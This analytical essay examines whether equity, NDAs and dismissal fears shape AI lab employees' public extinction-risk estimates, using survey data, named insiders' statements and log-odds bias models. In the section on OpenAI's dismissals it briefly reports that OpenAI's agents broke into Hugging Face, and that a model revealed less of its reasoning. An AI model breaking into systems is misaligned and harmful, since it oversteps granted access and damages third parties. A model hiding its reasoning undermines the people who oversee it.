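Employees may keep quiet because they fear being fired or because they have signed a non-disclosure agreement. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr studied what happened when the law weakened these agreements. After the #MeToo movement drew attention to agreements that had hidden sexual harassment, California, Illinois and New Jersey barred employers from using them to conceal unlawful conduct at work. The researchers followed reviews on Glassdoor, where current and former staff rate their employers, in these states and others.

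After the change, average ratings in the three states fell by a few percent compared with elsewhere, and more reviews mentioned harassment. This is probably because people who were already unhappy began to say so, since workplaces are unlikely to have become worse just as employers lost a way to hide problems.

The agreements in this study seem to have held people back even though an employer would have had trouble finding out who had broken one, since Glassdoor doesn't publish reviewers' names. That is consistent with the former OpenAI employee's concern for keeping promises, and with people being unsure what their contract forbids. The effect was modest, though. A fall of a few percent in the average rating means that most reviewers wrote much the same reviews as they would have otherwise, as one would expect if most of them had nothing damning to say.

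The comparison between states is imperfect because the three that passed these laws were probably the ones where harassment was already getting the most attention, which alone could have produced more complaints. People who write reviews are also a small, unrepresentative part of any workforce.

The laws covered only unlawful acts, not complaints about reckless but lawful conduct. Google's change of November 2026 is closer to that case. It rewrote the lifetime ban for new hires but not for existing staff. People from both groups will leave over the next few years, and researchers could compare what they publish. Google's promise not to enforce the old clause will make the difference between the groups less clear, and the newer hires will have seen less by the time they leave.

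### Drug trials that drug companies pay for

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on how a sponsor's money affects expert conclusions. In 2017 Cochrane, an international network that pools the results of medical research, published a review of this evidence, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al.). The review combined 75 papers that each compared manufacturer-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with studies the manufacturer did not fund.

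Sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as independent studies, and their conclusions favoured the sponsor's product 1.34 times as often. If 50 of every 100 independent studies conclude in favour of a drug, about 67 of every 100 sponsored ones do. The conclusions of sponsored studies were also less likely to match their results.

Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies were about as good as the rest on standard quality checks, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. So the sponsor's influence on the results probably enters somewhere those checks don't cover. A company can test its drug against a weak rival or a low dose, measure the outcomes that are likely to improve, and leave disappointing studies unpublished. It may also simply pay for trials of drugs it already has reason to think will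 work, which would be selection rather than bias.

An AI lab that evaluates its own models faces the same choices. Its staff can test carefully for dangerous abilities and report the result accurately, and the result can still be reassuring because of which abilities they tested, how hard they tried to draw them out and when they stopped. A researcher who made each of these choices in good faith would have no failed test to hide and no confidential fact to take to a regulator.

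The review is mainly useful here as a point of comparison for how much sponsors influence published conclusions in a field with strict rules, registered trials and competent rivals who can repeat the work. Public evaluations of AI models have less of all three safeguards. The review doesn't measure what any scientist privately believed, and the sponsors were companies, not shareholders on the research team.

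### How far the findings carry over to AI labs

The studies of unemployment benefits and state secrecy laws give the strongest evidence of cause and effect, and both are about speech. In each, a change made speaking less risky while the facts stayed much the same, and more people spoke. The evidence on belief comes from comparisons that are easier to dispute, between jobs, companies or dates of return to the office, but its findings are consistent. Mortgage managers, savers and recalled workers all had good access to information about a risk close to their work, and none of these groups was especially cautious.

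Most of the evidence on employees speaking out concerns wrongdoing. A clerk who finds invented sales knows that somebody has broken the law and can prove it with the invoices. A court or a settlement later more or less confirms that she was right. Petra has no comparable proof for her 15% estimate of catastrophe. The studies of fraud therefore apply best to AI cases that resemble fraud, such as a lab hiding a failed test from a regulator or misleading investors about it. A reward like the one in healthcare would not encourage general warnings either, because it pays a share of a fine, and nobody can fine a company for a risk that it takes legally.

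The mortgage managers are the better guide for Petra's estimate, because they broke no rule by being optimistic and informed people could disagree about the question they faced. But economists did the housing study because there was a crash, and they have much less reason to examine the home purchases of insiders who were calm about a danger that never arrived. In 2008, some people worried that a new particle collider near Geneva would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The physicists who reassured them had careers that depended on the machine, and they were right. A collection of studies about bubbles, frauds and epidemics will make insiders look worse at recognizing danger than they usually are.

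The mortgage managers also found out within a few years that they had been wrong, which lab staff may never do. Equity stakes at AI labs are much larger, too. To identify companies whose staff owned a lot of options, Dyck and colleagues used a cutoff of $6,699 per employee, which put a company in the top quarter. Anthropic's unvested options averaged about $9 million per employee in 2026, more than 1,300 times as much. No study of ordinary employees covers amounts close to that, and the effect needn't grow in proportion. If $7,000 is enough to keep someone quiet, a larger sum may have no further effect. Someone who can sell $9 million in equity also never needs another employer's good opinion, so she has a freedom that the clerk with the worthless options didn't have.

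## Risk estimates from current and former lab staff

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, four months after he joined. The company's vesting cliff was six months, so he left with none of its equity. He was 27 and had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that those who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030, but he gave no probability.

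Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), replied within an hour and a half that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at ">10% within the next decade" and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a related team at the company, as saying, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." On 10 September, Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that AI was ">10% likely to kill all humans", according to The Standard. OpenAI had dismissed him within three weeks.

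These posts seem at first to show that equity does not keep lab staff quiet, because they appeared ten weeks before Anthropic's stock-market listing, when anyone who frightened investors stood to lose money.

### The figures and what they mean

A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects the highest estimates that other staff gave around the same time.

| Speaker | Position when speaking | Chance of extinction | Period or condition |
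|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Alignment lead, Anthropic | Over 10% | Next decade |
| Mikita Balesni | Safety researcher, OpenAI | Over 10% | None given |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None reported |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None given |
| Marcus Williams | OpenAI | 70%, as reported | Within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown |

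Averaging these figures would be a mistake because they are estimates of different things. Williams's 70% applies only to a world without regulation or a slowdown. If he put the chance of regulation or a slowdown at 50%, and thought either would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 40%.

"Over 10%" is also vaguer than it looks. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% estimate inside a lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. People may also have picked up the number from one another. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), Kauk asked 241 language models a standard survey question and got a median answer of 10%. He thinks the models mostly echo what people have written. If 10% has become the stock answer, insiders who give it are not making independent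 judgments.

An estimate of "over 10%" could hide a large shift caused by an equity stake. Someone who would have said 14% without a stake and someone who would have said 40% can both honestly say "over 10%."

Of these speakers, only Coxon has described his equity in any detail. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon was two months short of his vesting cliff at Anthropic and still owned equity in OpenAI. On an ordinary four-year schedule, reaching the cliff would have given him an eighth of his grant, shortly before the listing. Hubinger's and Marks's holdings are not public, but both men lead teams, and Anthropic's unvested options averaged about $9 million per employee that year.

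### The Palisade interviews

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, filmed interviews with 22 people who work or used to work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It had published 12 of them on a website, frominside.ai, by the end of September. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports that Irving compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, and that Nanda called his own figure of at least 10% absurdly high. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, said that a superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it. Jeffrey Ladish, the only former Anthropic employee in the series, said he had left because AI development needs real government oversight. (Ladish has also run Palisade itself.)

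Palisade says in its FAQ that the speakers are not representative. It approached people through its contacts, those who agreed to be interviewed mostly had something to say, and safety team members are overrepresented. It also says it broadly agrees with Coxon. The twelve interviews therefore show that some insiders hold these views, but not how common the views are.

When the conversation turned to marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Her warning is candid but hard to act on, because a listener should lower her estimate if her pay gives her a reason to exaggerate how powerful AI is, but raise it if her pay gives her a reason to feel comfortable about her work. Cain and colleagues found that people told about an adviser's conflict of interest discounted the advice too little, even though they knew which way the conflict would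 bias it.

Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger. He may well be right about his work, but he also has a reason to want to believe this, because it lets him stay. An interview can't show how much that reason influences his belief.

### What researchers say in surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in California, has surveyed AI researchers four times, most recently in December 2024, though it didn't publish those results until September 2026. It asks for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It contacts people who have published at major AI conferences, most of whom don't work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

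| | 2023 survey | December 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to this question | 1,321 | 1,489 |
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 18% |

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the first of these surveys, which had 2,778 respondents, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median doubled by the second survey, but the mean hardly changed. Most people answer in round numbers, so a few researchers moving from 5% to 10% can double the median. The quartiles are more informative, and Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives them as 1%, 10% and 25% for December 2024. Irving's 50% is therefore higher than the estimates of at least three-quarters of the researchers who answered.

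Hubinger's figure is further above the survey median than it seems. His estimate of over 10% covers only the death of everyone within the next ten years, while the surveyed researchers had no time limit and could count outcomes in which humanity survives without any power. The survey also came 21 months before his post, so part of the difference may reflect newer evidence.

Survey estimates depend heavily on who answers. About a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions in the 2023 survey and declined to take part because he thought they took the viewpoint of people who already feared extinction (Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). If many sceptics did the same, the published average is too high. Selection can have a much larger effect. *Views on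 AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a close variant of the question to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. The median answer fell between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The wording differed slightly and the answers came two years later, but most of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey, which asked for opinions rather than probabilities, favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development. This appears to be a survey of 103 published researchers that the news site Cybernews ran online from 1 to 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving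 AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% somewhat plausible, but 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. Even a random sample of 103 could be off by nine points either way.

The headline figures from these surveys combine people who work for AI companies with people who don't. Separating industry from academia would help a little, although "industry" includes chip designers as well as people testing Anthropic's next model, and professors can own shares too. It would be more useful to ask respondents how much equity they hold in AI companies, but no public survey seems to have asked that alongside a risk estimate.

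The closest thing to a survey of the relevant staff is an anonymous questionnaire from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI promises a report on how staff experience risk and whether they raise concerns. It says it won't compare companies, so that nobody has a reason to make their employer look good. That is sensible, but it would have been valuable to compare staff at Anthropic with staff at Google DeepMind, who hold shares that depend less on AI.

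In another anonymous study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts answered in three rounds and put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of risk. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction. The University of Queensland (2026) says the researchers removed names to limit the influence of individual interests, but anonymity only counters pressure to stay silent. It does not prevent those interests from shifting the experts' judgment.

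### Speaking with a large stake

Hubinger and Marks spoke while they probably held a lot of equity, so a large stake does not always silence people. But the size of a stake matters only if staff might lose it, and in September the chance of that looked tiny. Anthropic had promised in 2024 not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage staff from raising safety concerns. It declined to comment on the posts, and four days later its chief executive publicly called for a slowdown. At OpenAI, Paul Christiano joined the board and its safety committee on 9 September. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. If Petra owns $10 million of equity and sees a 0.1% chance that a post like Hubinger's would cost her all of it, her expected loss is $10,000. Many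 people would accept that loss to say something they thought the world should hear.

In July, a larger group of AI company staff had already signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international tools for slowing the development of automated AI research. A copy of the signatures that akrolsmir saved on 28 July (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) lists 1,134 people. Of these, 533 were from Anthropic, about a tenth of the staff it had in September. The Anthropic signatories include Jared Kaplan, a co-founder whose stake was worth about $20 billion at the listing. Three-quarters of all signatories gave their names, whereas the four current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter about the right to warn all withheld theirs.

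The two letters carried different risks for signers. The 2024 letter accused companies of keeping staff quiet, while the 2026 letter blamed no company and was signed by OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's co-founder. Even so, 267 people withheld their names from the 2026 letter, which their own bosses may have signed, so something still made them cautious.

Insiders' omissions fit the theory that people weigh each statement separately. Hubinger went further than most by saying that his own employer had no plan, but that was a general judgment that required no confidential facts. VandeHei and Allen describe the September warnings as vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". A specific warning, such as an account of a failed test on an unreleased model, would have broken a non-disclosure agreement and possibly securities law.

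Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Drake Thomas, who works on Anthropic's technical staff, says he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of humanity surviving. One percentage point of extinction risk is 80 million lives on average, so if his stake were $10 million, he would be paying about 12 cents a life. There is no reason to doubt that he would do so. His actual choice, though, is whether to resign, speak out or sell for an uncertain and probably tiny gain in humanity's chances. His statement is therefore good evidence about his values but weak evidence about how equity affects his everyday judgment.

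Coxon did give something up, but he otherwise had unusually little to lose by speaking out. He said publicly that he was leaving the industry altogether (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*), so he didn't need another lab to hire him. The exception was his OpenAI equity. OpenAI decides when its former staff can sell, and he criticised the company anyway.

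### Wendy Hall's suggestion

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging about AI's dangers could be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI approached their listings, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. A warning that a product could kill everyone does imply that the product is extremely powerful. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* describes a related suspicion, that the biggest companies talk up the danger to attract regulation that newcomers would struggle to meet.

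Coxon had tried to preempt this in his original posts, writing that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". The next day he told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is true of Anthropic, but he also has OpenAI equity, which would rise if talk of danger raised the value of every leading lab. However, he had just written that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which was probably not meant to promote its shares.

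His answer also applies only to people who have given up their equity, and Hubinger, Marks and Thomas still had theirs. Thomas replied that he and his colleagues were simply scared and that this wasn't "galaxy brained marketing" (marketing too clever to be plausible), but someone who was marketing would also deny it.

The content of the warnings is better evidence that they aren't marketing than the denials are. Someone promoting a company by calling AI dangerous should add that the company can control it, but Hubinger said that AI is dangerous and that his company does not know how to control it. Hall herself then pleaded with investors not to put money into a company with such values. If she expected them to listen, she can't also have thought the warning was effective marketing.

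Anthropic sold shares at $83 in November, compared with $58.90 in May, so the warnings didn't prevent a successful listing. It is unclear whether they raised the price, lowered it or had no effect, because the company had no public share price in September.

The motive is also much weaker for one employee than for the company. Suppose Petra's warning made her company, worth $1 trillion, 0.1% more valuable. The company's owners would gain $1 billion, but Petra would gain only $10,000 on a $10 million stake, and she would risk annoying her managers. So the marketing theory is better at explaining why employers let engineers post warnings than why engineers post them. A company that finds general talk of danger harmless, or even useful, has no reason to stop sincere people from talking about it.

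### Who speaks up

Perhaps only unusual staff speak out. Zeteo listed nine insiders who had sounded the alarm by 10 September, and several of them work on safety. People who believe AI is dangerous are more likely to choose that work, and their job is to think about what could go wrong. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that working out how to stop AI from killing everyone had been his "day job".

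Coxon is an exception because, as a pretraining researcher, he helped build the models. Anna Wang, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called his view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". The hundreds of signatures in July also make it hard to attribute such views to a few eccentrics. But people tend to befriend colleagues who think like them, so Wang's peers may not resemble the rest of the company. Nine-tenths of Anthropic's staff also did not sign the letter.

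Some insiders are much less convinced. Coxon complained that many people at OpenAI had not taken the danger seriously. Jason Wolfe, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who was plainly worried about the pace, wrote, "I don't know what my probabilities are on literal extinction". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objects to the claims themselves, arguing in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Staff who put the risk at 1% have little reason to announce it, and few reporters would contact them if they did.

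This makes the public estimates a poor test of whether equity shifts beliefs. Suppose Petra has four colleagues, and without any stake the five of them would put the risk at 30%, 15%, 9%, 6% and 3%, an average of 12.6%. Equity then lowers every estimate by a third, to 20%, 10%, 6%, 4% and 2%. If only people at 10% or above speak publicly, the public hears 20% and 10%. Their average is 15%, which is higher than the team's average without equity, even though equity lowered everyone's estimate.

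The same example shows why lab staff sounding more worried than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed proves little. Insiders might have seen alarming things, the alarmed ones might be more likely to speak up, or both. In any of these cases, equity stakes and non-disparagement agreements could still be lowering the risk estimates that staff give.

### Senior staff and private fear

Marks's remark that senior staff worry more bears more directly on whether equity shifts risk estimates than any of the numbers do. Senior people usually hold more equity, so if equity lowered risk estimates much, they should worry less than junior staff. Marks describes the opposite of the pattern at NASA at the time of the *Challenger* accident, when managers were far more confident than the engineers below them.

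Marks's observation, an informed impression of his colleagues, could be true even if equity does lower estimates. Senior staff see more of what unreleased models can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* found that the median expert attributed 67% of all catastrophic risk to AI if progress were rapid, compared with about 30% if it were slow, so somebody with early evidence of rapid progress should be more worried. Anthropic was founded partly out of concern about safety, so its early staff may also have been more worried when they joined than the thousands who came later. And senior staff who sold equity in earlier tender offers may no longer feel much pull from what they still hold. Comparing people who joined in the same year could separate these explanations.

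Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that "I hear the same people express fear privately". If he is right, the people with the most equity withhold some of their concerns in public, and their private views have not shifted enough to make them comfortable.

He had worked at both companies, so he was in a position to hear such things. But he named nobody, quoted no private figure and had spent only four months at Anthropic. VandeHei and Allen offer some support, writing that they had spoken for months with dozens of people inside these companies, who sounded "increasingly spooked and concerned". Those conversations were with reporters, though, so they weren't quite private either, and people often voice fears to colleagues more dramatically than they would in writing.

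Executives also expressed concern in public. Coxon himself told Mills that serious leaders in the industry were "on record" about the possibility of extinction, and in September OpenAI's chief scientist called for "extreme caution". Their private and public statements therefore probably differ in tone and degree. Some of the difference may arise because the risk from current models is a separate question from the risk from future ones. In its August risk assessment, Anthropic called the risk from its models low but said it was less confident of this than before. Hubinger likewise wrote in a follow-up that current models pose a "low" risk and that he fears what self-improving systems could become. An executive can therefore sincerely describe today's models calmly to a reporter and express fear about the next few years in private.

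Where the gap is real, money may not be the cause. According to Coxon, the executives wanted to sound sensible, which is a concern about reputation. Both companies also had confidential stock-market filings pending, and their lawyers would have urged caution regardless of who held equity.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI announced on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed the safety researchers Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Three weeks earlier, Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that the company allowed him to say so.

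OpenAI says that it dismissed the three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mint republished. On 1 September the technology site The Information published a story about how OpenAI's newest model, Astra, worked, and reported that it revealed less of its reasoning than earlier models. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

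All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking any. Their accounts of what OpenAI told them differ:

- Korbak says the company accused him of dealing with a third party through unsanctioned channels. Greenblatt was working on METR's investigation of the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI had assigned Korbak to that investigation. Talking to METR, he says, was his job.
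- Balesni had been pressing companies to promise not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss this with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from what he shared.
- Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year before, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

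The Associated Press (2026) reports that the three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and that Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI answered in a post on X that there had been a "breach of trust" but gave no details.

Their public risk estimates probably weren't why they lost their jobs. About 330 OpenAI employees had signed the July letter, Williams had reportedly put extinction at 70%, and Christiano had joined the board while warning that most people could die. OpenAI also had a real leak to investigate. It is much less clear whether their internal campaign over readable models played a part. They had opposed a change that might make models more capable. They say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled, and OpenAI has published no evidence.

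The colleagues who remain know that three outspoken people lost their jobs after talking to an outside researcher, and this matters more to them than whether any of the three broke a rule, which they can't determine. Korbak says colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but such fear is what one would expect.

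Suppose Petra works at OpenAI, has $3 million of unvested equity, and used to think there was a 1% chance that speaking frankly with an outside auditor would get her fired. If she now thinks the chance is 5%, her expected loss of equity rises from $30,000 to $150,000, even though her contract hasn't changed. A colleague who has sold all his shares and has none left to vest has no equity to lose, but if fired he would still lose his salary, his access to the models and any say in how the company builds them. A foreign employee might also lose the right to stay in the country. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clauses in 2024, and tender offers have turned some staff equity into cash, but neither change protects staff from dismissal.

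Dismissal also removed most of what the three stood to lose by speaking. Balesni and Korbak joined OpenAI in 2025 at the earliest, so on an ordinary four-year schedule they can't have vested more than 44% of a first grant, and they presumably lost the rest when they were dismissed. Within days they criticised the company by name and in detail. Like Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, who resigned from Google DeepMind that month, they spoke most freely around the time they left.

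The fear Korbak describes would affect what staff share with auditors rather than posts like those of September. An employee can still write that she puts the chance of extinction at over 10%, but she may hesitate to show an auditor the logs that worry her, and outside reviewers depend on staff who are willing to do that. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's people access much like an employee's, except to subjects such as the design of its models, and OpenAI has run a similar trial with METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Korbak wants the companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, so that employees know beforehand which conversations could get them fired.

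## Estimating the size of the effect

Korbak's colleagues may well be afraid to talk, but nobody has measured how many lab staff hold back or how far their private estimates have moved. It is still possible to estimate how large the effect would be under stated assumptions, and which decisions it could change. Experiments and field studies suggest values for some of the inputs, but the inputs remain assumptions, and the method of combining them does not come from a published study.

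### Shift as a subtraction

A shift in someone's risk estimate can't be a fixed number of percentage points, because someone who puts the risk at 2% can't lower it by five points. Log-odds avoid this problem. The odds of an event are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening, so a 15% risk has odds of 15 to 85, or about 0.18. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number, here −1.73. We can subtract any amount from the log-odds and the result still converts back to a probability between 0% and 100%.

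Suppose Petra would put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if she had no stake. If her equity lowers her log-odds by 0.5, to −2.23, her estimate falls to 9.7%. If it lowers them by 1, her estimate falls to 6.1%. In the earlier example, a $10 million stake took her estimate from 15% to 5%, which is a shift of 1.2. Mayraz's model of wishful thinking uses the same log-odds scale.

| Estimate with no stake | After a shift of 0.5 | After a shift of 1 |
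|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| 15% | 9.7% | 6.1% |
| 40% | 28.8% | 19.7% |

### Evidence for 0.5 and for 1

Three results from auditing, medicine and mortgage finance convert to gaps in log-odds.

| People or studies compared | Result | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors who imagined working for the company, or for an outside investor | 29% and 21% approved the accounts | 0.4 |
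| Drug studies with and without the manufacturer's money | 67 and 50 of every 100 conclude in the drug's favour | 0.7 |
| Mortgage managers and share analysts | 12.1 and 7.0 home purchases per 100 homeowners in 2005 | 0.6 |

A shift of 0.5 falls among these figures, but every row is weak evidence for it. The auditors answered yes or no instead of giving a probability. The other group may also have become stricter because they imagined an investor as their client, so the gap between either group and a neutral auditor could be well under 0.4. The drug figure assumes that half of independent studies favour the drug, and it includes the effect of withholding disappointing trials, which isn't a change in anyone's judgement. The mortgage managers may have bought more homes because their incomes were rising.

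Nothing in the table supports a shift of 1. The shift could still be that large, because lab staff have far more money at stake than anyone in an experiment, nobody pays them for an accurate estimate of extinction risk, and the evidence is ambiguous, which tends to make bias worse. The case for a shift near zero is about as good. Barron found no wishful thinking about money, and when Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the lawsuit experiment, their analysis favoured no effect. A range from 0 to 1 seems reasonable, with 0.5 as a guess at the middle.

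Shifts of this size are not unusual. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers that 89 people in the Harvard audience gave before and after the event. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% (0.26 in log-odds), and their median rose from 50% to 70% (0.85), though they chose among 20-point bands, so the median could move only in large steps. Wording matters about as much. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey reports that random groups of researchers received slightly different questions about extinction, and that the median was 5% or 10% depending on the version, a gap of 0.75 in log-odds. If a study worded the question differently for staff and for outsiders, an effect of wording could therefore look like an effect of equity.

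Medical statisticians already correct published results for suspected bias. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis* combined data on bias in other trials with the opinions of four experts, who read a summary of each trial and independently judged how biased it was. It made the correction in log-odds too. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) used experts' opinions to correct a set of studies on a treatment in pregnancy. The correction moved the combined result by only about 10% but almost tripled its variance, making the margin of error about 1.7 times as wide.

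Correcting Petra's estimate has a similar result. If she says 5%, and a listener thinks equity has lowered her estimate by between 0 and 1 in natural log-odds, the listener would expect her to have said between 5% and 12.5% without a stake. The listener has learned that her number is less precise than it sounds, but not that it is wrong.

Turner and colleagues corrected for weak study methods and for studies that fitted the question badly. Nobody seems to have used their approach to correct experts' estimates for the shares those experts own. *Bias adjustment in meta-analysis using expert opinions* warns that corrections based on opinion may be too small, and Manzi and Forster, in *Biases in Bias Elicitation*, discuss the biases of the experts who supply those opinions. Anyone qualified to estimate how much equity distorts an engineer's judgment probably already has views about AI companies.

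### One hundred staff

In a hypothetical lab with 100 staff, fifty believe the risk of catastrophe is 2%, thirty believe it is 10% and twenty believe it is 40%, for a mean of 12%. These proportions are invented but not outlandish. Half of this group puts the risk at 10% or more, as did at least half of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey in December 2024. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten researchers in the Cybernews poll of October 2026 gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century.

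If half of the most worried say nothing, the public hears from 90 people with a mean of 8.9%. If half of the least worried say nothing instead, the public hears from 75 people with a mean of 15.3%. Silence can therefore make staff look less or more worried than they are, depending on who stays quiet. The twenty most worried people account for two-thirds of the true mean, so the mean changes more when ten of them stay quiet than when ten others do.

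Surveys often report the median, which is even less stable in this group. It is 6% when everyone answers (midway between 2% and 10%), 2% when half of the most worried don't answer, and 10% when half of the least worried don't.

Staff can also answer but understate the risk. If the twenty most worried all say 20% when they believe 40%, the mean drops to 8%, which is lower than if half of them had refused to answer. Even a survey that everyone answers could miss this completely.

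The most and least worried staff both have reasons to keep quiet. The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday* reported that after Coxon resigned, an Anthropic employee wrote in a company chat, "It's what we've all been saying," and added that it was now "just public-facing". This suggests that some worried staff had been talking only to each other. People who put the risk at 2% have little to announce. If half of each group stays silent, the remaining 65 people have a mean estimate of 11.5%, almost exactly the mean for the whole group, even though more than a third of the staff have said nothing.

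### When the decision changes

If equity has also shifted the risk estimates of everyone in the group by the same amount, the public would hear the mean shown in the table.

| Shift | Everyone answers | Half of the most worried silent | Half of the least worried silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 8.9% | 15.3% |
| 0.5 | 8.3% | 6.0% | 10.6% |
| 1 | 5.5% | 3.9% | 7.1% |

An outsider who hears "about 8.5%" can't tell whether ten worried people are keeping quiet or everyone's belief has dropped by 0.5. If everyone's belief drops by 0.5 and the calm staff keep quiet, the result is 10.6%, close to the no-stake figure, because the two errors happen to offset each other.

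Whether shift and silence change a government's decision depends on its risk limit. Suppose it would halt a project if insiders put the risk at 10% or more on average. It would halt this one if there were no shift or silence, but would let it continue in six of the other eight cases. With a limit of 3% it would halt the project in all nine cases, and with a limit of 20% it would halt it in none. One reader of Hanania's article on expert disagreement argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response, which is to cut the risk by a few orders of magnitude. For anyone who agrees, every figure in the table leads to the same policy.

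Inside a company, the limits are likely to be lower and the estimates closer to them. Under the earlier rule, the company holds back any model with more than a 1% chance of causing serious harm. A shift of 0.5 changes that decision only if the judge would have put the chance between 1% and 1.6% without a stake. For a shift of 1, the range is 1% to 2.7%. A stake therefore changes the verdict only on borderline releases, and nobody outside the company knows how many of those there are.

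The company could correct for this in advance. If it feared a shift of 1, it could lower its limit from 1% to 0.37%, and biased judges would then hold back the same models as unbiased judges using the 1% limit. If the feared bias didn't exist, the lower limit would delay some models that deserved release. Lowering the limit is easier than finding expert judges with no stake, but the people who choose the correction may own shares themselves.

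### Measuring a shift

The most direct test would be an anonymous survey that asks staff for a risk estimate, the rough value of their vested and unvested equity, and when they joined. Existing surveys fall far short of this. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, only 9 of the 227 experts who gave a type of organisation worked at a frontier AI company.

Nine people are too few to detect a shift of any plausible size, because experts' estimates vary so much. In the December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. That gap is 3.5 in log-odds, seven times a shift of 0.5. If lab staff disagree as widely, a survey would need about 420 people with large stakes and 420 with small ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5, or about 105 in each group for a shift of 1. Anthropic alone has enough staff for either survey,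 but comparing only people hired in the same year, to allow for seniority, would require a larger sample.

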